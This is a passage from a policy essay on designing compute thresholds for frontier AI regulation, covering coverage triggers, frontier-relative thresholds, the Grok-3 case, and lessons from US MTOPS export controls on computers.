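### How developers could game each response

Unlike carmakers, who gained by staying below their limit, developers under a coverage trigger gain when the industry exceeds it, and they gain most if the rule lapses entirely. Suppose the count is exactly 20 models and compliance costs a large developer $50 million a year (an invented figure). One more run above 10^26 FLOP, which a 2024 estimate put at $70 million, would pay for itself in about 17 months if it made the rule lapse permanently.

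Counting developers instead of models largely prevents this. If the drafter has to count models, the law can cap how many each developer adds. With *n* models from developer *d* and a cap of *c*, the count becomes

*N* = Σ min(*n*_d, *c*)

With a cap of two, OpenAI's eight models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would have added only two to the total.

The choice of response also changes who has a motive to push the count past the limit. A company with a model above 10^27 FLOP gains nothing from a tenfold increase in the threshold, because its model stays covered. Smaller developers do gain, but an extra $70 million run is a much larger expense for them.

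A company could raise the count of developers by splitting into affiliates, so the law needs a definition of common control. The tax code already has one. The IRS gave companies in the same "controlled group" one shared limit, and it counted a parent and its subsidiaries as a group when ownership exceeded 50 percent. An AI law could copy this test, but the test would miss a cloud company that owned 49 percent of a laboratory, paid for its training run and had the right to use its model. The law should treat that company and the laboratory as one developer too. It should also apply the ownership test to any day in the previous year, so that a company can't avoid it by selling 2 percent of a subsidiary just before the count.

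A step gives developers a different incentive, to train just below the new line. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP could cut it by 10 percent and escape every duty, probably with little loss of performance. Half steps narrow the gap between the old and new lines. Keeping the fixed-hazard duties at 10^26 helps more, because the developer then escapes only the search. The law could also let officials classify a model by its capabilities, as the EU AI Act does, but this brings back the official judgement that a self-executing clause is meant to avoid.

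A top-20 rule works better if it ranks developers by their largest training run rather than ranking models. If it ranked models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could take most of the places, as they do on Epoch AI's list, and each new flagship would push out another company's model. A developer near the bottom of the ranking might also time a large run to finish just after the annual count and so gain a year without duties. The law can prevent this by covering any developer as soon as its run passes the last published cutoff. It can also keep each developer covered until it has been outside the top 20 for two counts in a row, so that those near the cutoff don't move in and out every year. The rule will then sometimes cover 22 or 23 developers.

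When the response removes only some duties, the remaining exemption needs careful wording. If the law required a search only for models that are "materially more capable" than earlier ones, each developer would have a reason to describe its model as ordinary. A compute threshold leaves less room for argument, but it misses strong models trained with less compute. The standard tests that every covered developer still has to run can catch some of these models. If a model beats the best earlier result on any of the tests, its developer should have to do the full search, regardless of training compute.

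## Tying the threshold to the largest training runs

A coverage trigger changes nothing until somebody has counted the models or developers above the line. A frontier-relative threshold needs only one figure, the size of the largest training run so far:

*T* = *f* × *M*

Here *T* is the threshold, *M* is the training compute of the largest run to date, and *f* is a fraction that the law fixes. The rule covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest if *f* is one tenth, and within half an order of magnitude if *f* is about 0.32.

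The fraction also determines how long a model stays above the line. If the largest run grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time in years before a record-setting model drops below the threshold is

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln *g*

With fivefold annual growth, that takes about 17 months if *f* is one tenth and less than nine months if *f* is 0.32. A drafter who wants the duties to last as long as people use the model should check how long this takes before choosing *f*.

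### Where the idea comes from

Kumar and Manning call these "frontier-connected thresholds" and refer readers to Appendix A of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. Anderljung and colleagues write there that the models at the frontier change over time. They offer several ways to define frontier models without endorsing any, and they do not give the formula.

The simplest threshold is a fixed one, such as 10^26 FLOP. They also suggest a threshold that falls as new models do better on standard benchmarks, to allow for algorithmic progress, and compare this to the way American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. A frontier-relative threshold instead rises as the largest training runs grow.

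Another of their definitions covers only models that are likely to outperform the most capable model already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. That threshold can rise as frontier models improve, but only after somebody has tested the models below it. Under the formula, the threshold rises as soon as a developer finishes a larger training run, regardless of what the smaller models can do.

The EU's AI Act has a similar aim but doesn't include a formula for updating its thresholds. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend them when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art". The Commission has to decide when an amendment is necessary and what the new thresholds should be.

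Kumar and Manning illustrate a more mechanical version, though they don't propose it as policy. At the start of each three-month period, a regulator notes the largest existing model. Developers then have extra reporting or transparency duties for any model they train during the period that is larger than that model or within one order of magnitude of its size.

With a fixed period, developers know the threshold for the next three months. But Epoch AI puts the length of the largest recent training runs at about 100 days, so a run that starts in one period will usually end in another. The law therefore has to specify which date determines the threshold for a run. The start date is better for developers because they can know their duties before they spend the money.

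### Why the number of covered models stays roughly level

Kumar and Manning forecast how many new models each year would fall within three distances of the largest run. These are their medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| Distance from the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| One order of magnitude | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
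| One and a half orders | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

By comparison, their medians imply about 7 new models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 34 in 2028. A one-tenth rule would therefore cover twice as many new models as the fixed threshold in 2025, but fewer than half as many in 2028.

The reason for the stability is easiest to see in a formula. Let *s* be the largest run's share of all the compute that developers spend on training in a year. If the rest is spread across sizes in the way Kumar and Manning assume, with their *k* equal to 1, then equal amounts of compute go to equal ranges of model size. Dividing each amount by the size of the models it pays for, and adding up from *f* to 1, gives the number of models above the line:

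*N* = ln(1/*f*) / *s*

The number of models the rule covers depends on how concentrated the industry is, not on the total amount of compute. If every developer's training compute grew tenfold, every run would be ten times larger and the rule would cover the same number. Kumar and Manning's range for *s*, the largest run's share, is centred on about 16 percent for 2025 to 2028, which gives about 15 models for a one-tenth rule. If the largest run took half that share, the number would double.

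For 2024, they fixed the largest run at the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of drawing it at random. This put far more models close to the largest run and raised their median for that year to 31.

The actual counts also varied more than the medians. The database has 7 models within one order of magnitude of the largest in 2020, then 19, 16 and 11 in the next three years. Kumar and Manning's method gives medians of 12, 9, 9 and 9 for the same years. All four actual counts fall inside the 90 percent intervals, but the interval for 2021 runs from 5 to 34. An agency with enough staff for nine models in 2021 would have had more than twice the work it expected.

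Epoch AI's projection allows for much larger changes. Its three scenarios for 2030 have 3, 11 and 56 notable models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. These numbers are assumptions that Epoch fed into its projection, so they are not independent forecasts, but it gives reasons for each:

- The 11 extends growth of 11 percent a year since 2010.
- The 3 is the historical median. Epoch considers it a reasonable guess for any year because the upward trend is weak, and it would fit a world in which only one or two developers can still afford the largest runs.
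- The 56 assumes that 18 percent of all notable models are near the frontier, which is closer to the rapid rise between 2019 and 2024.

The formula roughly reproduces the middle scenario. Epoch says that all training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, so *s* is about 20 percent and *N* is between 11 and 12. For *N* to reach 56, the largest run's share would have to fall to about 4 percent. Epoch calculates that its aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts of power for training, but it expects all AI data centres together to have about 100 gigawatts by 2030. It calls the scenario plausible but unlikely. A one-tenth rule is therefore likely to cover between a few and a few dozen models each year, though nothing in the rule prevents a larger number.

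Both studies are more reliable here than for fixed thresholds, because their database covers the largest models best.

All these figures count new models in a single year. In Kumar and Manning's illustration, a model's status depends on when its developer trained it, so the developer's duties for that model continue after a larger training run sets a new record, and the total number of covered models would keep growing. Adding up their medians gives about 60 models by the end of 2028, compared with 81 above a fixed threshold of 10^26. If the law instead compares every model with the current threshold, older models drop out and the total stays low. Duties that protect users of a particular model work better if the model stays covered. Comparing models with the current threshold is enough for an open-ended search for new capabilities, because the developer will normally have finished the search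 by the time the model drops out.

### What Grok-3 would have changed

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models shows how far a single training run can move the threshold. Before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest estimate on the list was 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A rule set at one-tenth of the largest estimate would have put the threshold at 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have covered all 18 of the models then available that have compute estimates on the list.

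Grok-3, which Epoch estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and 17 of the 18 models would have dropped below it. These include GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, both at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, although neither had changed and nobody had learned anything new about what they could do.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which predates both, would have been the only older model still above the line. It clears the line by only 9 percent, and Epoch estimated its training compute partly from benchmark scores, so even that result is uncertain.

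If the threshold is set half an order of magnitude below the largest training run, it starts at about 1.6 × 10^25 and covers 13 of the 18 models. Grok-3's release raises it to 1.45 × 10^26, above all 13. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released later the same month, would also have fallen below it, at 6.4 × 10^25. The next model above the threshold would have been Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May, at a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, so the law might have applied only to xAI for about three months.

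Resetting the threshold every three months would have reduced this problem slightly. If the periods had started on January 1 and April 1, the old threshold would still have applied to GPT-4.5. Letting models keep their original status would also have kept GPT-4o covered. But a competitor that trained an identical model in April would have had no duties, which is hard to defend unless the duties concern only what is new.

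A developer that earned most of its revenue from several older models could train one enormous model, never release it, and so raise the threshold enough to exempt the older ones. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for a 10^26 run, the computation for a run as large as Grok-3 costs roughly $320 million. The law can discourage this tactic by counting only runs whose models carry the duties. The developer would then have to accept the duties for at least one model to escape them for the rest.

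### When nobody knows the largest run

A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if Grok 4 is still the largest, and about 3 × 10^26 if the size of the largest run has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4. A developer with a 10^26 model would have duties only in the first case.

The mandatory reports described earlier would give an agency the figures for developers within its reach, but publishing the threshold would reveal one company's training compute, which confidential reporting is meant to protect. Anyone who knows that the threshold is a tenth of the largest run can multiply it by ten to get that run's compute. The agency can't keep the threshold secret, because developers need to know it to comply.

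Deciding whether to count foreign runs is harder still. If a Chinese laboratory announced a run of 10^28 FLOP and American regulators accepted the claim, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would rise to 10^27 FLOP and might exempt every American developer except the very largest. If regulators ignored foreign runs and the claim was true, the threshold would be too low and the rule would cover more American models than the legislature intended.

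Counting an exaggerated run raises the threshold too far and ends duties that should have continued. Overlooking a run does less harm, because the threshold stays where it was and models that already had duties keep them. The law should therefore count only runs that the agency can verify, even though smaller developers may then stay above a threshold that should have risen past them.

### When the best models use less compute

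The largest run doesn't always produce the most capable model, as the earlier comparison of Grok 4 and GPT-5 showed. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch's published figures don't show this drop. Its mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, and its later, speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, so the claim depends on a higher figure for GPT-4.5 than the list gives. On either account, OpenAI trained its newest flagship with far less than five times the compute of its predecessor.

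With Grok 4 as the largest training run, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run still covers GPT-5, whose estimated training compute is about a third above it. A new largest run of about 7 × 10^26 FLOP would raise the threshold enough to exempt GPT-5.

The threshold also can't fall, because the largest run *to date* never gets smaller. Suppose a company uses 10^28 FLOP to train a mediocre model, and everyone else then builds better models with a tenth of that or less. A one-tenth rule would keep exempting them until somebody trained another model near that size. Using the largest run of the previous two years would allow the threshold to fall.

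A rule could instead count *effective compute*, which multiplies the actual operations by an allowance for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler call it a highly promising metric that needs more research. To use it here, the agency would have to work out how efficiently each developer trained its model, which in practice means testing the model. A general allowance that rises with time wouldn't help, because GPT-5 came out only a month after Grok 4 and would get almost the same multiplier.

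Cohere's policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) proposes a dynamic threshold based directly on test results. It would cover models in the upper percentiles on a regularly updated set of benchmarks for capability, safety or risk. Cohere would also rank each type of model separately, so that image generators are compared with other image generators. The company is itself an AI developer, and the primer draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab.

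This would cover a strong model however little compute its developer used. In Epoch's three scenarios for 2030, a rule for the top 10 percent of that year's notable models would cover about 7, 16 or 31 models, a narrower range than the 3 to 56 models with training compute close to that of the largest run.

But the result depends heavily on which models are ranked. If every fine-tuned version on a public website counted, 5,000 new uploads would add 500 places to the top 10 percent. Developers also couldn't tell whether a model was covered until they had built it. Anderljung and colleagues want a definition that developers can apply before training, since regulation may cover development as well as release. And a company near the cutoff would have a reason to make its model perform badly on the tests. As the previous section suggested, benchmarks are more useful as a supplement to the compute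 threshold than as a replacement.

### Testing the remedies

Several methods can stop a single training run from moving the threshold too far. We can test them on the Grok-3 case, using the same 18 older models and a fraction of one tenth each time.

| Rule | Line before Grok-3 (FLOP) | Line after Grok-3 (FLOP) | Older models still covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1 |
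| Largest run, with a minimum of 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Average of the three largest | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 10 |
| Second-largest run | 3.8 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 18 |
| Largest run, rising at most threefold a year | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 in the first year | 13 |

**A minimum threshold** works like the floor under the top-20 rule, so the line is the larger of the minimum and *f* × *M*. A minimum of 10^25 doesn't change the line set by Grok-3, which is already higher, but it protects small developers when the largest run is modest. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues for a clear exemption of this kind, perhaps at 10^26, so that academics and small firms can be sure the rule doesn't cover them.

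A minimum of 10^26 operations would have a larger effect. The threshold would stay there until a training run passed 10^27, so for now the rule would work like the existing state laws. Grok-3's training run could not have raised the threshold enough to exempt any developer those laws would have covered. This minimum is the easiest addition to justify in an American bill.

The average of the three largest runs rises from 4.2 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, proportionally about half as much as the record. If the threshold is tied to this average, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B stay covered. But one run still raises the threshold enough to exempt eight older models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which falls short by about 2 percent.

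An ordinary average gives the largest number too much weight when the runs differ by a factor of ten. The second-largest run is a better reference, because one outlier can't raise it above the previous record. The law should count only the largest run from each company, so that it would take two developers to raise the threshold a long way. Otherwise, xAI could have raised it alone when it followed Grok-3 with Grok 4. Publishing a threshold based on the second-largest run would still reveal one company's training compute. An average of five companies would hide the individual figures fairly well, so a drafter may prefer it.

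If the rule lets the threshold rise at most threefold a year, the threshold takes just over two years to adjust fully to Grok-3. The delay gives developers time to prepare and the agency time to test the models that are about to drop out of coverage.

A cap that is too low slowly defeats the purpose of the rule. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold a year for three years, but the cap lets the line rise only threefold a year. The run is then 125 times larger and the line 27 times higher, so a line that began at a tenth of the largest run is now at about a forty-sixth. The formula for *N* gives 24 models a year instead of 15. With a cap of fivefold a year, the line keeps up with ordinary growth and takes about a year and five months to catch up after a jump like Grok-3's.

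None of these remedies depends on whether the models dropping out are harmless. A drafter could add that condition by borrowing the definition based on tested models from *Frontier AI Regulation*, so that the threshold never rises above the largest model that has passed the tests. After Grok-3, the threshold would have stopped at whatever level the tests supported. This rule could still miss dangerous models, because a smaller model with a better algorithm or better data can be more dangerous than a larger one that passed. It also returns some of the decision to whoever runs the tests.

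An American law could reasonably set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the second-largest developer's biggest training run, with a minimum of 10^26 operations and a limit on increases of about fivefold a year. This threshold should apply only to duties to look for new capabilities, not to those that guard against fixed hazards.

### The open-weight test in US export rules

The US government briefly had a rule with a different moving reference point. The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025. As Kumar and Manning describe it, the framework placed requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. It reportedly exempted closed models no more powerful than the best open-weight model.

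Controlling the export of a closed model achieves little if anyone abroad can download an equally good one. The reference point for export controls is therefore the best model outside the government's control, whereas a frontier-relative threshold is set relative to the largest model anyone has trained.

Tying the threshold to open-weight models makes it easier to observe, because these models are public and anyone can examine them. A foreign release could move the threshold, but that would be correct because the capability would be available. An unusually large training run by a closed developer would not move it.

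The exemption's effect depends on what "powerful" means. If it means training compute, the exemption had no effect at first, because the largest open-weight model on Epoch's list at the time, Llama 3.1-405B, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold where the controls began. The exemption could also have stayed without effect for years while open-weight models caught up in ability. For example, Kimi K2.5 scores almost as high as GPT-5, but its release would not have exempted any closed model under a compute test.

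If "powerful" means capability, someone has to choose the tests. A closed model might match the best open-weight model at general reasoning but be far better at hacking. An official who looked only at a general score would exempt it, even though that level of hacking ability was not yet freely available. Officials should therefore compare models separately for each hazard.

The framework never provided evidence on these points. In May 2025, days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

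### Thresholds that follow population and national income

Moving thresholds work without much trouble elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of the population. If the population changes by 5 percent or more, the European Commission must adjust the number so it again equals 10 percent.

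American merger law has a similar mechanism. Companies must notify the government before completing a large acquisition. In 2000, Congress set the basic size threshold at $50 million and required yearly adjustments in line with gross national product, the total income of the country's residents and businesses. The threshold, which the Federal Trade Commission publishes each year, had reached $126.4 million by 2025.

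Both laws still require information from individual companies. A platform has to report its number of users, and merging companies have to value their deal. But the thresholds depend on statistics for Europe's population and national income, which government offices publish for many other purposes. A single platform or merger can't noticeably change these statistics, and if a company disputes its own figure, everyone else's threshold stays the same.

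The largest training run has none of these advantages. Its size is one company's private figure, and that company may have a stake in the resulting threshold. It is also a maximum, so a single new run can change it completely, while each person or firm adds very little to totals like population and national income. The merger threshold took two decades to rise by a factor of two and a half, whereas Grok-3 would have raised a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run by a factor of nine in one step.

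A legislature could make its threshold as predictable as those in these laws by writing a growth rate into the bill, so that the threshold rises on a fixed schedule regardless of what anyone trains. Suppose it starts at 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 and rises fourfold a year. It would reach 4 × 10^26 a year later and 6.4 × 10^27 at the end of 2028. Interpolation between Kumar and Manning's medians suggests that about five models would be above the threshold on each of those dates. Developers would know every future threshold in advance, the agency would have no company secrets to protect, and nobody could change the threshold with one enormous training run.

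The schedule fails if the largest training runs stop growing. If the largest run had stayed at Grok 4's 5 × 10^26, the threshold would pass it after about 14 months, and the law would then cover nobody. The bill could suspend the yearly increase whenever fewer than five models would remain above the new threshold, but the agency would then need a count of models again.

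## How US export thresholds for computers were overtaken by ordinary machines

US export controls on computers are the closest precedent for a compute threshold that came to cover far more than intended. The US government required a licence to export any machine above a set speed, to keep fast computers away from foreign weapons programmes. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so officials had to keep raising the threshold, and in 1997 Congress made that harder.

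### A threshold that rose almost a thousandfold

The rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. This is a rating of hardware rather than of a training run, and a machine rated at 2,000 MTOPS could in theory perform two billion operations each second.

A company needed the Commerce Department's permission for each export of a computer above the threshold, but could ship computers below it without applying. The threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). It rose to 1,500 in 1994. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) then divided the world into four tiers. Companies could sell computers of any speed to Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, and almost no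 computers to Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, and the thresholds given below from 1996 onwards are for that tier.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Ordinary machines (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Intel 386 chip: about 6 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) | Computers of up to 7,000 expected to be widely available within two years |
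| August 2000 | 28,000 | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | One Itanium chip: 6,500 |
| 2004 | 190,000 | Most new desktop computers: 6,000 to 12,000 |

A new desktop computer in 2004 was 30 to 60 times faster than the 1992 threshold. Companies could ship it to China without a licence only because officials had raised the threshold seven times between 1994 and 2002.

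Officials neglected some less prominent thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) mentions an anti-terrorism control that still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from the 1980s, so it covered practically every computer on sale. That may have suited a near-embargo, but the bureau also found that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS limit in a rule on processing licence applications while they raised the main threshold. An AI bill that repeats its compute threshold in several clauses could have the same problem, so the drafter should define the number once and refer back to it.

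By 2000, officials were setting the threshold just above the speed of machines they expected to be in mass production soon. In August 2000, manufacturers expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so President Clinton chose 28,000. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (then the General Accounting Office), describes this approach.

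This method kept ordinary buyers out of the licensing system, but it did not show that the newly exempt computers were harmless. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of them ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August 2000 increase opened to civilian buyers in Tier 3. Some of the 47 might have run on slower machines, since the study recorded what people used, not the minimum they needed. Still, the increase was based on which computers were on the market rather than on the danger they posed, much as a frontier-relative threshold is based on the size of the largest training run.

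### Findings that foreign goods were just as good

Export law also had a procedure for removing controls that no longer worked. The *Export Administration Act of 1979* required the Secretary of Commerce to continually review whether buyers in controlled countries could get comparable goods elsewhere. If the Secretary found that enough goods of sufficient quality were available to make a licence requirement ineffective, the Secretary could not require a licence while that remained true.

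The President could override such a finding by determining that ending the control would harm national security. The Secretary then had to publish the decision, the reasons for it and its estimated economic impact. Amendments in 1985 also required the President to negotiate with the countries supplying the goods. If the negotiations had not succeeded within a set period of at most 18 months, the licence requirement had to end despite the override.

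The procedure was slow and rarely ended a control. By July 1987, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), the Commerce Department had begun 35 formal assessments and completed nine. Two led to the decontrol of saws that cut silicon wafers and a type of infrared detector. In three cases the department concluded that the existing rules already didn't require a licence, and in four it found no comparable foreign supply. None of the nine concerned a complete computer. They took 16 months on average, although the act and its regulations provided for 90 days, and one unfinished case had been open for 47 months.

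GAO attributed the delays partly to the evidence the department needed. The department had to show that a foreign product was comparable in quality, the Soviet bloc could obtain it, it was not of American origin, and there was enough of it to meet the bloc's military needs. Department staff collected brochures, questioned manufacturers and visited trade fairs.

The other cause was disagreement with the Defense Department. The law required Commerce only to consult Defense, but Commerce was reluctant to publish a finding that Defense opposed. Defense often disputed findings that favoured decontrol but had never disputed one that went against it. The two departments also disagreed about how to share evidence. Commerce offered to let Defense officials read it at Commerce's offices, but Defense wanted copies.

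Even after a positive finding, lifting controls could take months. Commerce published its finding on wafer saws on July 8, 1986, and six days later it dropped the licence requirement for sales outside the Soviet bloc. Getting America's allies to agree to sales inside the bloc took another eight months. Clearing the American delegation's instructions took two of those months because Commerce and Defense disagreed.

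By early 1988, both houses of Congress had passed bills that would have ended the licence requirement whenever Commerce missed its deadline. Under the existing law, officials could keep a control in place by delaying. An AI law that narrows when officials find a capability to be widely available needs a similar rule for cases where they make no finding.

Congress repealed the underlying section of the 1979 act in 2018, but the regulations still contained this procedure in May 2026, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* shows. The government estimates that companies will make only two submissions a year, each taking 255 hours, according to *Commerce Seeks Info on Foreign Goods for Export Tweaks*, PolicyRisk's summary of a 2026 notice.

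Some of this work would be easier for open-weight AI models, since officials would not need to prove that foreign buyers can obtain them or that there are enough copies. They would still have to test the models to show comparable quality. Speed also matters more than it did for wafer saws. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they become more than eight times larger in the 16 months that an average finding took. By contrast, a coverage count based on mandatory reports needs only each developer's training compute, so nobody has to judge whether two products are equivalent.

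### The 1997 act and its waiting period

After the government relaxed its rules in October 1995, licences for high-performance computers fell by almost 90 percent, according to the opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing in 1998. Congress then learned that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American machines. Russia had installed 16 IBM computers at the site where the Soviet Union designed its hydrogen bomb.

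Congress responded in the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998, which Clinton signed in November 1997. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, required anyone who wanted to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country to notify the Commerce Department. The heads of five agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them objected in writing, the exporter needed a licence.

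The President could raise the threshold of 2,000, but first had to send Congress a report on whether other countries sold comparable computers, on all the potential military uses of machines at the new level, and on the effect of those uses on national security. The new level took effect only after a waiting period of 180 days, which Congress shortened to 60 days in October 2000.

The President could raise the licence threshold immediately, but raising the notice threshold required a waiting period. The licence threshold rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000. The notice threshold stayed at 12,500 until February 28, 2001, according to the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). Manufacturers expected to sell a four-processor computer rated at 24,000 MTOPS in autumn 2000. A company could send one to a buyer in China without a licence, but it still had to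 notify the government and wait ten days.

People disagreed about how much of a burden the notices were. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, warned that they "could create a bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project, a research group that works against the spread of weapons, countered in *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* with testimony by a Commerce official, William Reinsch, that companies were exporting only about two affected computers a week. Exporters wanted the 180-day wait shortened, according to a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000, but some security officials had serious concerns.

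A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing cited a GAO finding that more than 10 percent of the notices led the government to require a licence application on security grounds. At two notices a week, that would be about ten cases a year.

The act also required the Commerce Department to check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a Tier 3 country. Congress had provided a way to raise the notice threshold but not the threshold for these checks, and it linked the two only in October 1999. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 checks were overdue, some on machines that were no longer fast enough to be controlled. A coverage trigger could leave a similar backlog unless the law specifies what happens to unfinished audits and reports when a developer is no longer covered.

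The act was also hard to repeal. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending export controls on high-performance computers because there was no longer a meaningful standard for them. He kept the controls because the act required them, and recommended that the next administration seek its repeal. In May 2003 the House rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207. The reporting duty was still in force in 2011. The President's report went to Congress that February, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, before the government raised the threshold to a level its international partners had agreed in December 2009. In 2017 President Trump delegated these reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

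By then the rules affected few sales. In fiscal 2004 companies applied for licences to export $35 million worth of computer equipment, technology and software to China, while American exports of computers and components to China came to $780 million. Repeatedly raising the threshold had prevented most of the harm that a fixed one would have done to trade.

The increases in the threshold lacked the careful justification that Congress wanted. GAO found that the report for the August 2000 increase covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications and did not discuss the national security implications of any of them. The increase went ahead because the act required a report and a delay but had no provision for an incomplete report.

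The next dispute was about officials' forecast that servers with 32 Itanium processors would become common in 2002. The government raised the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS early that year, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) says the justification focused on how available computers at that level were. IT World Canada reported that GAO surveyed ten companies, found only one that had a 32-processor Itanium server, and called the decision "analytically weak". GAO's review came out in August, five months after the increase took effect.

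The waiting period therefore kept the notice threshold below the speed of ordinary machines without ensuring that the increases were well founded. In an AI law, a similar delay could also leave the rule too narrow. If the obligations had lapsed and a new danger appeared, officials would have to wait 180 days to restore them. If training runs were growing fivefold a year, the largest would more than double in that time.

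### A limit on each machine

The licensing system controlled computers one at a time, a weakness that raising the threshold could not fix. By 1999 people had linked readily available computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. When the threshold rose to 28,000 MTOPS the next year, a country could get two and a half times that speed by buying only machines that needed no licence. GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, which was in Tier 3. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said such clusters were harder to operate than to build, so the controls still caused some inconvenience.

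Buyers could also add processors to a computer after it was exported. In 1998 GAO recommended that the government study two remedies: rating each computer at the highest speed it could be expanded to, and requiring physical changes that prevented upgrades beyond the allowed level.

In April 2006 the government abandoned MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the old formula overstated the scientific ability of cheap mass-market systems by as much as a factor of two and did not separate them from specialized supercomputers. The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were typical of specialized machines:

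*A* = 0.9 × *V* + 0.3 × *S*

*V* is the peak speed of a computer's vector processors and *S* is that of its other processors, both in trillions of operations per second. The licence threshold became *A* = 0.75, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a cluster of ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion. The bureau chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters were already among the world's 500 fastest computers.

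Experts had been proposing replacements for MTOPS since 1999, but the 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, did not agree on the new formula until December 2005. The President then had to send Congress a report, because the 1997 act set its threshold in MTOPS. If legislators write FLOP into an AI statute, switching to a better measure is likely to be slow too.

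A training compute threshold doesn't have the same weakness, because it applies to the total work of every chip that trained the model, so a developer can't avoid it by dividing the run among many small computers. The most similar workarounds are distillation and dividing work among affiliated companies, and the counting rules described earlier can prevent most of this.

### Differences between exporting computers and training models

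An export licence requirement loses its purpose once buyers can get an equally good product elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Framework exempted some closed models for the same reason. But a developer's duty to secure its model or report an incident still protects people when a foreign rival has an equally capable model. Foreign availability is therefore a much better reason to drop an export licence requirement than to drop a safety duty.

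An outdated AI threshold would also affect far fewer people than an outdated computer threshold. In 2000, computer companies expected to produce tens of thousands of their new chips and systems per month, so a threshold that wasn't updated soon applied to office equipment. An outdated AI threshold would burden some smaller developers, but only those that can afford a 10^26 run. It wouldn't cover ordinary consumers the way a 195 MTOPS threshold would have by 2004.

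The American government also never let the licence requirement lapse on the grounds that too many computers exceeded the threshold. Each of the seven increases in the threshold worked like the step described earlier, except that an official had to decide to make it.

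## Making the trigger hard for regulators to override

The licence rules for fast computers should have ended when the Export Administration Act expired in August 2001, but President George W. Bush declared a national emergency and kept them in force under another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The government relied on that emergency until Congress passed a replacement act in 2018.

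Officials could respond to a coverage trigger in the same way. They could also redefine what the law counts, delay the count, reset the number by rule, or designate developers one at a time. Careful drafting can close some of these routes almost completely but can only slow officials down on others.

### Clauses that depend on a fact and clauses that depend on a finding

These two clauses look similar but work very differently:

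> If the Secretary finds that more than 20 developers have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, the obligations lapse.

> If more than 20 developers have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP by June 30 of any year, the obligations lapse on the following January 1.

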